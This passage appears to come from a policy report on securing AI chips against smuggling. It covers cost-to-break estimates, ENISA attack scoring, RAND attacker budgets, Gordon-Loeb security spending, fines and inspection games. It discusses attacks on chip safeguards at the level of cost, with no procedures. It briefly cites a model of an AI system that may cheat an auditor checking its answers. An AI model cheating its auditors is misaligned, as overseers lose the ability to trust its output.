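A buyer has to estimate *K* and *c* for a real chip. Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002) proposed measuring a product's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw. The maker can estimate this cost by offering a fixed reward for each new flaw and repairing every flaw that testers report. When the reports stop, the maker can claim that breaking the product costs at least the reward, because anyone who could do it for less would have collected the money. The maker can avoid overpaying by starting with a small reward and raising it.

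A competitor can set an upper limit on the cost to break the same product by buying a working attack on it. If a tester sells the attack for $50,000, a criminal could presumably have bought it for that price, so the cost to break is at most $50,000.

The upper limit is the more trustworthy of the two because the buyer has a working attack. An unclaimed reward is weaker evidence. Suppose a chip maker offers $1 million for a way to falsify location reports. The same method would be worth up to $130 million to smugglers with 10,000 chips, so a dishonest finder would sell it to them. Honest testers may not have tried, because they would need a $30,000 chip and a laboratory. The maker could also exclude physical attacks and then advertise the unclaimed reward as proof of security.

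Cost to break is also a poor guide to the cost of repeating an attack. Schechter suggests that a system costing $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, but adds in a footnote that this fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Anyone attacking a fleet of AI chips could spread it over thousands of chips.

Market prices are most misleading for states. RAND, an American research organization, discusses this problem in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its 2024 report on preventing theft of the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. An analyst might estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a tool that exploits a flaw in the Chrome browser to run an attacker's code. But a state that already maintains such tools and reuses them pays much less for one more operation. The full development cost may be a good estimate of *K* for a new smuggling ring but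 far too high for an intelligence agency.

### Points for effort

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products, measures the effort an attack takes in points rather than money. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives the version for smartcards in the EU's certification scheme. Evaluators give points for the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, inside knowledge of the product, the number of samples needed and the equipment. They add points if the attack depends on special test samples that ordinary customers cannot get.

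Evaluators score each attack twice. "Identification" is the effort of devising and demonstrating the attack, which corresponds closely to *K*. "Exploitation" is the effort of repeating it on another device by following written instructions, which corresponds to *c*. The table applies ENISA's points to two invented attacks, one on chips with separate keys and one on chips with a shared master key.

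| Factor | Separate keys: first success | Separate keys: each repeat | Shared key: first success | Shared key: each repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Under a week: 4 | Over a month: 5 | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Experts in several fields: 7 | 0 |
| Inside knowledge | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 | Critical: 6 | 0 |
| Samples | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | 0 |
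| Equipment | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 4 | Several custom types: 7 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 25 | 0 |

The shared-key attack gets no points for repetition because ENISA assumes that the instructions already contain the stolen key. Evaluators then add the points from the two phases. Both attacks total 25 points, so a product whose easiest attack was either of these would be rated as resistant to attackers of "moderate" potential (25 to 30 points; 31 or more is "high"). Smugglers would much prefer the shared-key attack, since it opens every chip after one success. A government buying protection for a fleet should therefore ask for each phase's score separately.

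The usefulness of a stolen key also depends on how quickly the issuer can cancel it. In one of ENISA's examples, the issuer deactivates a lost card's individual key within days, so an attack that takes a week is useless. If the card contains a key used throughout the system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. But the owner of a diverted AI chip will not report it lost, so the issuer has to discover the diversion before it can cancel the key.

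Points do not convert into dollars. ENISA classes equipment by purchase price: up to €10,000 is standard, €10,000 to €200,000 is specialized, and anything above that generally counts as "bespoke". These prices are not the cost of an attack, since an attacker may be able to rent the machine or use one at a university.

Some of the assumptions fit smartcards better than AI chips. ENISA treats developing an attack as impractical if it needs 2,000 samples or more, but the operator of a single site in the invented fleet already has 2,000 chips. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers devices in protective enclosures, which are more like a sealed AI server, and assigns points differently. An expert adds two points to the identification score instead of five, and evaluators score samples by how fully they work. Totals from the two schemes therefore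 cannot be compared.

Evaluators have limited time to score an attack. ENISA expects testing a new smartcard chip from scratch to take about three person-months, and evaluators who run out of time estimate how long the full attack would have taken. A state, by contrast, can keep a team on the same chip for years. The developer benefits from a high score and can challenge the calculation before certification. If the developer and evaluators cannot agree, the certification body decides, so the score partly depends on how well each side argues.

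Scores also go out of date. O'Gara and colleagues report that electron microscopes and ion-beam machines, which help attackers examine and alter chips, are getting cheaper. A chip that scored high at its release may need a lower score before its four years of service end.

### Attackers by budget

A government can also start from what each kind of attacker could afford. RAND's 2024 report defines five classes of attacker, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses again to study how to protect AI research secrets.

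| Attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Professional opportunist | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state-backed group | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| Top state, highest-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Chip smugglers can treat $50 million spent on defeating a safeguard as an investment, so it would be wrong to conclude from RAND's budgets that only a top state could pay that much. RAND's classes describe outsiders stealing information, and a $1 million limit may be reasonable for a crime syndicate of that kind. At $30,000 per chip, the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case would correspond to about 83,000 chips, and the smugglers would recover the $50 million from fewer than one in twenty of them.

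RAND also assumes that a crime syndicate starts with no access to the organization it attacks, although it puts insiders in the same class of attacker. The owner of an AI chip, by contrast, has the chip, the building and the staff from the start. An owner with a modest budget may therefore manage attacks that RAND would expect only from a better-funded outsider.

The $10 million budget for an operation by a leading state-backed group also excludes the vast infrastructure the state has already built. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 such operations a year, while RAND's experts rated the chance that a single operation succeeds. If that chance is 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 64%.

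RAND's experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Many of the national security specialists it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on published cases will be too low. A vendor can exploit this uncertainty by claiming protection against "state-level" attackers without naming a budget. For a fleet of chips, the claim means little unless the vendor states both the attacker's budget and how many chips the attacker could break with it.

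### Evidence as a defense against states

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers by capability. Commercial evaders mostly alter firmware or exploit mistakes in the software that checks a chip's license. Well-funded groups outside government can also physically attack chips, but only selected ones. States can take a chip apart and alter its circuits. Ansari may underestimate commercial evaders, since academic teams have published physical attacks that broke the attestation guarantee of trusted processors using equipment that cost roughly $1,000 or less.

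Ansari argues that getting around a safeguard should cost commercial evaders and non-state groups more than complying with it. For a large fleet, this means the cost of evasion per chip should exceed the gain. Against states, Ansari settles for tamper evidence.

The lower standard for states makes sense because a state does not need to make a profit. If it wants the chips for its military, a cost of $16,000 per chip will not stop it. Its limit is its budget, *B*, which covers

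(*B* − *K*) / *c* chips

Suppose a state gives the operation $1 billion and spends $50 million of it on research. The remaining $950 million would pay for altering 9,500 chips if a laboratory attack costs $100,000 per chip, or 950 chips if it costs $1 million. Ansari claims that attacking thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive, but gives no cost per chip. At $100,000 each, a top-priority operation could afford to attack thousands.

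Tamper evidence gives the state another reason not to attack. Every chip it opens leaves a broken seal that an inspector might find, so the risk of exposure grows with the size of the attack. A state that can afford to alter 9,500 chips may still decide against it if discovery would end an agreement it values. This reasoning applies only to covert adversaries, and only if the owner cannot explain the evidence away. An owner who broke a seal on purpose will probably blame a careless technician or rough handling during shipping.

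Seals can't detect an attack that doesn't require opening the chip. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states. Someone who inserts a hidden weakness while a chip is being designed, manufactured or packaged can spread it to an entire production run without breaking any seals. The one-time cost may be enormous, but the cost per chip is close to zero. O'Gara and colleagues add that such weaknesses become harder to find as chips become more complex.

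Inspectors would have to look for these weaknesses in the chips themselves, for example by cutting open a sample and comparing its circuits with the approved design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison among the problems that still need research. They expect that, until researchers make substantial progress on such problems, cheaters will probably be able to get around technical checks built into AI chips or attached to them.

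## How much to spend on making the hardware harder to attack

If no affordable chip will stop every attacker, someone has to decide when to stop improving the chip's security. The usual starting point is a model from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They wrote it for companies protecting information such as customer lists, but noted that it could also help with protecting other assets.

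In the model, *L* is the potential loss, meaning the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attempts one. The vulnerability, *v*, is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the defender spends nothing more. Spending *z* dollars lowers that probability to *S*(*z*, *v*). Each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before, and no amount of money brings it all the way to zero. The defender wants to minimize

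total cost = *S*(*z*, *v*) × *L* + *z*

The total is lowest when the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Finding that point requires a formula for *S*, and one of the two that Gordon and Loeb used is

*S* = *v* / (α*z* + 1)^β

Here α and β describe how well the money works. If β is 1, spending 1/α dollars halves the vulnerability and spending 2/α dollars cuts it to a third. A larger β makes it fall faster. One more dollar then reduces the expected loss by αβ*vL* / (α*z* + 1)^(β+1). Setting this equal to one dollar and solving for *z* gives the best amount to spend:

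*z*\* = [(αβ*vL*)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

If αβ*vL* is 1 or less, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, and the defender should spend nothing.

### The model applied to the fleet

Suppose a successful attack would let smugglers divert a tenth of the invented fleet, or 100,000 chips worth $3 billion. If someone is certain to try and has a 20% chance of success, the expected loss is $600 million. Those chips are also worth about three days of American lead, which is roughly $1 billion or $10 billion at the two invented prices for a month of lead, so $3 billion is a reasonable middle value.

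If β is 1 and the first $10 million halves the vulnerability, then α*vL* is 60 and its square root is about 7.75. The best amount to spend is then about $67 million, or $67 per chip. This cuts the vulnerability from 20% to 2.6% and the expected loss from $600 million to $77 million. The total cost, which is the spending plus the remaining expected loss, is about $145 million.

Spending half or twice this figure raises the total cost by only about a fifth, so the budget doesn't have to be exact. Disagreement about the loss also has a limited effect, because with β at 1 the best amount to spend grows roughly with the square root of the loss. The best amount is $35 million if *L* is $1 billion and $131 million if *L* is $10 billion.

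How well the money works matters just as much, as the table shows for the original $3 billion loss.

| Cost of halving the vulnerability | Best spending | Remaining vulnerability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $23 million | 0.8% | $48 million |
| $10 million | $67 million | 2.6% | $145 million |
| $100 million | $145 million | 8.2% | $390 million |
| $600 million | Nothing | 20% | $600 million |

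The best budget is small when security is cheap, because a little money is enough, and zero when security is so expensive that the money would be wasted. A large security budget therefore does not prove that a chip is secure.

The most vulnerable part of a system may be the wrong place to spend money. Gordon and Loeb's other formula, *S* = *v*^(α*z*+1), describes assets that become extremely expensive to protect when they are very vulnerable. In one of their examples, spending is worthwhile only if the vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. Chips already in use with a flaw in their silicon are probably above that range, and the money for protecting them would do more good if it were spent on inspectors.

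*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide from Gordon and Loeb's group, turns their model into a procedure. An imaginary appliance company sorts its databases by value and vulnerability, then keeps adding $1 million to the spending on each as long as the addition prevents at least $1 million of expected loss. A $100 million database with a 60% chance of a breach receives $4 million, while an equally valuable one with an 80% chance receives $3 million, because the example assumes that spending reduces the risk faster where the vulnerability is greatest. A chip maker could divide its budget among firmware, keys and enclosures in the same way if it can estimate how much loss each extra million would prevent.

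### The 37% ceiling and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both of their formulas, the best amount to spend is never more than *vL*/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718. This is about 37% of the expected loss without any new spending, or $221 million for the fleet. If β is 1, the maximum is 25% of the expected loss, or $150 million.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the 37% ceiling holds for any *S* that is log-convex in spending. In a log-convex curve, the percentage of the remaining risk that each new dollar removes never rises as spending grows. The proof is short. Let *E* be the expected loss that remains at the best level of spending. The last dollar prevents one dollar of loss, which is a share 1/*E* of what remains. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share, so the original expected loss, *vL*, must have been at least *E*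 × *e*^(*z*\*/*E*). Writing *u* for *z*\*/*E*, this gives

*z*\* / *vL* ≤ *u* × *e*^(−*u*)

The right-hand side is never greater than 1/*e*, whatever the value of *u*. The mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov proved the same result independently in 2012.

Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convex curves. If protections work independently, their effects multiply. For example, if a seal stops half of all attacks and a sensor stops half of the rest, a quarter get through. A sensible defender buys the best-value protections first, so later purchases remove a smaller share of the remaining risk per dollar. But the argument assumes that the defender can buy fractions of a protection, and a partial chip redesign gives no protection.

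Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their ceiling on spending doesn't hold when there are fixed costs. Suppose the maker must first spend $200 million on a new design before the $67 million does any good. The total of $267 million is 45% of the expected loss, but it is still worth paying, because spending and remaining losses together come to $345 million, compared with $600 million if the maker spends nothing. If the fixed cost were more than $455 million, the best choice would be to spend nothing.

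The ceiling can also fail without fixed costs. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed curves that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions but require spending up to half of the expected loss. By dropping one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, Willemson raised the figure to nearly 100%. These curves start from

*S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*

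where *b* is the price of complete protection. When *k* is close to 1, the curve is almost a straight line, so each dollar achieves nearly as much as the one before.

A straight-line relationship between spending and loss prevented is quite realistic for AI chips, because a maker pays for protective parts chip by chip. Suppose an enclosure costs $500 and completely protects the chip inside. Enclosing a fleet of one million chips costs $500 million and prevents $600 million of expected loss. If smugglers choose chips at random, every dollar spent, including the last, prevents $1.20 of expected loss, so the government should spend the full $500 million, or 83% of the expected loss. If smugglers can pick out the unprotected chips, enclosing half the fleet may prevent almost no loss.

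Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which drop the assumption that returns always diminish. In one, the curve is S-shaped, so the first dollars do little and later ones do much more. Research on a new safeguard may well follow this pattern, since a half-finished safeguard can be useless.

The 37% rule is therefore most useful to a company making small improvements to an existing safeguard, and is a poor guide to whether to build a new one. Gordon and Loeb also say they did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assume the defender cares only about the average outcome, and they expect a defender who fears a very large loss to spend more.

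### When the attacker responds

Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed, but smugglers consider the cost before deciding whether to attack. Suppose the 20% is now the chance that some smuggling ring can develop the attack. As in the earlier example, development costs $50 million, applying the method costs $2,000 per chip, and the ring gains $15,000 per chip. With 100,000 chips to divert, it makes a profit of $1.25 billion.

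Suppose every dollar of protective parts in a chip adds $100 to the cost of attacking it. If the government requires $67 of parts per chip, that cost rises to $8,700. The ring still makes $580 million, so it attacks anyway and the government has wasted its $67 million. The attack stops being profitable only when the cost reaches $14,500 per chip, which takes $125 of parts per chip, or $125 million for the fleet. That is much less than the expected loss of $600 million. If each dollar of parts added only $20 to the attacker's cost, reaching the threshold would take $625 million, which is more than the expected loss, so the best choice would be to spend nothing on parts.

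Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, analyze a more general version, adapted from a Cold War model of weapons deployment. The attacker can try repeatedly. Each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, and a success is worth *G*. The attacker chooses the number of attempts, *y*, that maximizes

*G* × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*y*] − *cy*

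Attacking stops being worthwhile when *s* falls to 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*). Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reaching this point the "Price of Deterrence". The table applies their formulas to a prize of $600 million and attempts that cost $60 million each. Fractions of an attempt represent smaller efforts.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts worth making | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
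|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 86% |
| 24% | 3.7 | 64% |
| 12% | 1.9 | 22% |
| 9.5% | 0 | 0% |

Cutting the chance of success from 50% to 24% makes the attacker try harder, which cancels part of the benefit. Further reductions are worth much more because they also discourage the attacker from trying.

In this model, the defender's best choice is always to pay the full Price of Deterrence, spend some smaller amount, or spend nothing. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, the best choice drops from full deterrence to no spending when the initial vulnerability passes about 80%. Ebel and Mitra also find that spending almost the whole potential loss can be rational, which is far above Gordon and Loeb's ceiling. Full deterrence becomes more attractive as the defender's loss grows relative to the attacker's gain. This favors deterrence for governments facing smugglers, since the damage from a diverted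 chip may be much larger than the smuggler's profit.

In practice the threshold is less sharp, because smuggling rings differ in skill and costs, so raising the cost of an attack partway will discourage some of them. The defender also has to estimate the attacker's gain, and Ebel and Mitra point out that each side could mislead the other with false estimates. A government should aim well above its best estimate of the threshold, especially since the black-market premium can double after the design is final. If the attacker is a state, the threshold may be too expensive to reach.

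Attacks may also come in bursts. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro et al., 2025) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to this case. The extension fits AI chips well, because other smugglers could copy a published attack within weeks, long before the maker could ship a new design.

### What a secure design adds to the price of a chip

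The cheapest proposals add almost nothing to the cost of a chip. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location-checking firmware would cost under $1 million, or less than $1 per chip in the invented fleet. The sealed enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose would cost much more, and its cost has three parts.

The first is design and testing, which becomes cheaper per chip as production grows. A $200 million design effort adds $200 to each chip if the maker spreads the cost over the million exported chips, but $40 if it puts the same enclosure on 5 million chips worldwide. Using one design everywhere can therefore be cheaper than making a special export version.

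The parts might add another $100, the made-up figure from the first fleet budget. Lost working time could easily cost more. If harder repairs, false alarms and compulsory updates together idle a $30,000 chip for 1% of its four-year life, or about 15 days, the owner loses $300 of its value.

These invented figures add up to $440 per chip, or about 1.5% of the price. If the expected loss is $600 per chip, the enclosure would have to prevent at least 73% of it to be worth buying. Halving the idle time would lower that to 48%, so an enclosure that technicians can open and reseal under supervision could be worth more than one with a slightly stronger case.

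Delay may be the largest cost. If the maker planned to sell the million chips evenly over two years, a one-month delay to finish a safeguard would postpone $1.25 billion of sales. The maker can avoid most of this delay by planning for the safeguard from the start, so governments have good reason to announce requirements years in advance.

### Why a chip maker spends too little

A chip maker deciding for itself counts only its own losses, such as fines, lost sales and damage to its reputation. Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou extended the model in 2015 to include losses borne by others. As *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains, the full loss to society is the private loss, *L*ₚ, plus the loss to everyone else, *L*ₑ. The ceiling on spending becomes

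*v*(*L*ₚ + *L*ₑ) / *e*

Suppose the chip maker would bear $150 million of the $3 billion loss, or 5%. With the original values of α and β, it would spend $7 million, leaving a vulnerability of 11.5%. The best amount for society as a whole would be $67 million. The additional $60 million would prevent another $269 million of expected loss, nearly all of it to other people. If the maker's own share of the loss were below $50 million, it would spend nothing.

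Competition can widen the gap. A maker that secures its chips raises its costs, and smugglers may then switch to a rival's chips, which would move the harm rather than prevent it. In *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, Farrow and Szanton (2016) include such diverted attacks in their extension of the model.

One way for governments to close the gap is to require every maker to meet the same security standard, so that a careful company would not lose sales to a careless one. Because of the threshold effect, the standard should set a minimum cost for attacking each chip instead of a minimum budget for security. A maker could satisfy a budget rule by spending $67 per chip and still leave smugglers a profit of $580 million. However, a fixed standard can become outdated before the chips do, because laboratory equipment gets cheaper.

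Liability would make the maker pay for damage to others. In theory, a maker that expected to pay the whole $3 billion would choose to spend $67 million without being told how. Farrow and Szanton used legal cases to estimate how far courts already make companies pay for losses their security failures cause others. Liability would be hard to apply to diverted chips because a court would have to decide, perhaps years after the sale, what a few days of national lead are worth and how much of the blame belongs to the smuggler.

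A subsidy avoids the courts but has to be very large. With a private share of 5%, the maker would spend the full $67 million only if the government paid 95% of the bill, or about $64 million. Taxpayers may object to giving that money to some of the world's most profitable companies. The maker would also be tempted to charge ordinary engineering work to the security program.

Making safeguards a condition of the export license gives the maker a much stronger incentive for very little public money. If the maker earns $10,000 on each chip (another invented figure), the licenses for the fleet are worth $10 billion to it, so it would accept even the $440 enclosure. The government can also change license conditions faster than Congress can change a law. Licenses work less well for chips that don't require one, including those sold at home and later smuggled abroad. A government that relied on licenses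 would have to require them for more destinations or combine them with a mandate.

Chip makers can fairly object that these costs fall on honest customers too. A price rise of 1.5% is unlikely to drive many buyers away by itself, particularly while Chinese-made chips are scarce. Foreign customers have more reason to worry that a safeguard will disable their chips by mistake, or that Washington will use it against them in an unrelated dispute. A cloud company in Malaysia might accept a less powerful chip to avoid these risks. If enough buyers did the same, Chinese chip makers would gain customers and revenue, and the United States would lose some of its control over who gets advanced chips.

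This objection is much stronger against safeguards that can shut a chip down than against those that only report its location or show tampering. A government could partly answer it by setting legal limits on when it may use the shutdown function and by compensating owners for mistaken shutdowns. Compensation for a week-long mistaken shutdown of a 2,000-chip site would cost less than $300,000, at the earlier figure of $41,000 a day.

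## How likely detection must be to deter cheating

The threat of punishment discourages smugglers in the same way as expensive attacks, by cutting their expected profit. The size of the cut depends on how often the government catches them. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker argued that people break rules when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

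For smuggled chips, let *m* be the resale premium and *k* the fine, both as multiples of the transaction's value. Let *p* be the chance that the government catches and punishes the seller. The smuggler collects *m*, but with probability *p* has to give it up and pay *k* as well. Smuggling stops paying when *p*(*m* + *k*) is greater than *m*, so the chance of punishment has to exceed

*p* = *m* / (*m* + *k*)

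The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section sets the maximum civil fine at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page puts the fixed amount at $374,474 after adjusting for inflation. The fixed amount is the larger limit only for small sales. Someone who sells a single $30,000 chip could be fined more than 12 times its value, but for seven or more chips, twice the value is larger.

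The head of US export enforcement, Peters (2026), told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that these fines were too low to deter violators. He suggested fines starting at four times the value of the transaction, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. A House bill, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would set the maximum fine for future violations at four times the transaction's value. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 for the bill in April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), and Senator John Kennedy has introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Higher fines were still pending in September, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

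The table shows the required chance of punishment under both maximums. The 28% premium is the one that the broker known as Mike earned.

| Maximum fine | 28% premium | 50% premium | 100% premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the value (current law) | 12% | 20% | 33% |
| Four times the value (proposed) | 7% | 11% | 20% |

### Prison, empty companies and delay

These percentages assume that every smuggler the government catches pays the full fine at once and suffers nothing else. Changing that assumption can greatly raise or lower the required detection rate.

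| Outcome for a smuggler the government catches | 50% premium | 100% premium |
|---|---|---|
| Pays twice the value at once | 20% | 33% |
| Also forfeits all the money from the sale | 14% | 25% |
| Forfeits the money from the sale but cannot pay a fine | 33% | 50% |
| Pays twice the value, but three years later | 30% | 51% |
| Pays only half the value | 50% | 67% |
| Has an even chance of paying nothing | 40% | 67% |

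Someone who willfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison, a criminal fine of up to $1 million and forfeiture of the gross proceeds. Suppose a smuggler would pay $10 million to avoid the likely prison sentence. For a sale of 20 chips worth $600,000, that equals an extra fine of almost 17 times the chips' value, and the chance of punishment needed to deter the sale at a 100% premium falls from 33% to 5%. For a sale of a whole site's 2,000 chips, it falls only to 32%. Prison therefore deters small dealers much better than large ones, unless sentences grow in proportion to the size of the sale.

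A prison sentence also requires an arrest, and many of the people involved live outside the United States. Penalties elsewhere can be light. Taiwan, for example, plans a maximum of five years in prison and a fine of about $92,500, roughly the price of three chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

Fines do not deter a shell company whose owners have already moved its money elsewhere, and raising the fine from twice the value of the transaction to four times makes no difference. An established server maker has more to lose, because the government can ban it from all trade in controlled American goods, which could cost it far more than the fine. Penalties therefore work best when the law makes a company with assets and future business responsible for where the chips go. A deposit that the buyer pays before delivery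 would have a similar effect.

The row for delay uses an invented interest rate of 15% a year, which makes a penalty three years away seem about a third smaller. Delays of about that length are realistic. According to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company that June. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that Commerce put Megaspeed on its export blacklist only in late November 2026. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell had accused Commerce of holding back despite repeated warnings.

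Many violators pay less than the maximum fine. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, paid the maximum of $252.5 million, twice the value of its transactions, in February 2026, but LexBlog calls this uncommon. The engineering company Exyte reported its own violation and paid $1.5 million. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99 Related Violations in China* (2026) puts the maximum for Exyte at $5.7 million, so the company paid about half the value of its transactions. Discounts for self-reporting lower the average penalty, but they also reveal cases that investigators would have missed. Peters warned Congress not to discourage such reports when it raises fines.

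Other cases end without any penalty. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler testified in July 2026 that investigators had more leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025. Those figures cover all controlled goods, and a warning letter may be the right response to a minor mistake.

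### Is enough smuggling punished?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 25% of chip smuggling is eventually discovered. If the government promptly imposed the maximum fine in each of those cases, it would deter smugglers who earn a 50% premium but not those who earn 100%. A fourfold fine would deter both groups.

But if only half of the detected smugglers pay the full fine, the chance of punishment is about 12%. That is too low to deter either group under current law, and a fourfold fine would deter only the group earning 50%. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, only 10% of smuggling is detected. The chance of punishment is then 5%, and even a fourfold fine would deter neither group.

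The persistence of smuggling is further evidence that the expected penalty, as smugglers perceive it, has been too low. Kessler told Congress that many businesses had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business". He argued that this has changed, and total BIS penalties did rise from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. However, some of the largest recent fines fell on established companies that sold design software or manufacturing equipment. Such fines may have little effect on someone who sets up a new shell company for each shipment.

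ChinaTalk argues that export controls need a "BNP Paribas moment", after the French bank that agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for violating US sanctions. One very large penalty could change what other companies expect, even if the true chance of detection stayed the same.

Doubling the fine deters a smuggler about as much as doubling the chance of punishment, and it is much cheaper. Congress can raise a fine with a vote, but detecting more smuggling requires more staff. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said at the February hearing that only 11 officers were doing checks overseas. The committee that backed the fourfold fine also approved bills to station more officers abroad and to reward whistleblowers. Rewards are attractive because an employee who watched workers load the trucks may know more than an inspector could learn in a week.

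### The inspection game

Becker's rule takes the chance of detection as fixed, but a government may inspect less when it expects people to comply. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which an owner decides whether to divert chips while an inspector decides whether to check.

Suppose the owner of one site would earn a $30 million premium by diverting its chips if no inspector came, but would pay a $120 million fine if one did. An undetected diversion does $20 million of damage. An inspection costs $200,000 (an invented figure) and always catches a diversion in time to prevent the damage. The fine goes to the treasury, so the inspector gains nothing from it. Payoffs are in millions of dollars.

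| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Owner diverts | Owner −120, inspector −0.2 | Owner +30, inspector −20 |
| Owner complies | Owner 0, inspector −0.2 | Owner 0, inspector 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, the owner complies, and checking wastes money. If the inspector then stops checking, the owner diverts the chips, which makes checking worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

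Let *q* be the chance of an inspection. The owner is indifferent when the expected premium equals the expected fine:

30(1 − *q*) = 120*q*, which gives *q* = 20%

This is Becker's required rate for a 50% premium. Let *s* be the chance that the owner diverts. The inspector is indifferent when the cost of checking equals the damage it is expected to prevent:

0.2 = 20*s*, which gives *s* = 1%

If Congress doubled the fine to $240 million, the inspection rate would fall to 30/270, or about 11%, but the diversion rate would stay at 1% because the fine does not appear in the inspector's equation. With fewer inspections, the chance that a site diverts its chips and escapes detection would rise slightly, from 0.80% to 0.89%. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the diversion rate, as would doubling the inspector's reward for a catch, which here is the $20 million of damage prevented.

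The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime and policing in 1989. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern in a model of an AI system that gives answers and an auditor that checks them. They add that the two sides may not settle at the equilibrium. If each keeps adjusting to the other, years with little cheating can lead to fewer inspections, then more cheating, then another burst of enforcement.

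*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Heiko Rauhut and Marcel Junker, 2009) reports two laboratory experiments in which volunteers could steal money and inspectors could pay to check on them. Heavier punishments reduced inspections, as the theory predicts, but they also reduced theft, which the theory does not predict. The volunteers apparently responded to the size of the punishment without fully working out how the inspectors would react to it.

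The volunteers played for small sums, and a professional smuggler may think further ahead. But a government agency adjusts its inspections much more slowly than a player in a laboratory, because its budget is often fixed a year in advance. A fourfold fine would therefore probably reduce chip smuggling, at least at first. The reduction would be smaller if Congress later used the fine as a reason to hire fewer inspectors.

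### Committing to an audit rate

The inspector can avoid the mixed equilibrium by announcing an audit rate in advance and sticking to it. The mathematician Michael Maschler analyzed this kind of commitment for arms control in the 1960s. In the example, an owner who knows that the chance of an inspection is slightly above 20% has no reason to divert anything. The inspector has to announce the rate but keep secret which sites it will inspect.

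For the invented fleet's 500 sites, a 20% rate means 100 inspections a year, at a cost of $20 million. Without commitment, the inspector would expect to lose $100 million a year in inspection costs and damage combined. With commitment, doubling the fine would reduce the inspections needed to 56, at a cost of about $11 million. If the premium rises to 100%, the inspector needs 167 inspections under the current fine. The government should leave a margin above the calculated rate because it does not know each owner's premium.

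The audit rate must also be higher if inspections miss diversions or violators go unpunished. If an inspection finds only 80% of diversions, and the government punishes only half of the owners it catches, the rate has to rise from 20% to 50%. Better prosecution can therefore save a lot of money on inspections.

The promised audits are hard to sustain. If the policy works, inspectors visit 100 sites a year and find nothing, and a finance ministry looking for savings will soon ask why it pays for the visits. A law that fixes the minimum number of audits would help. Aarne and Grunewald's proposal to make importers hire accredited auditors would also help, because the audits would no longer depend on the government's annual budget. Publishing the number of completed audits would show owners that the threat of an audit is real.

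### The covert adversary

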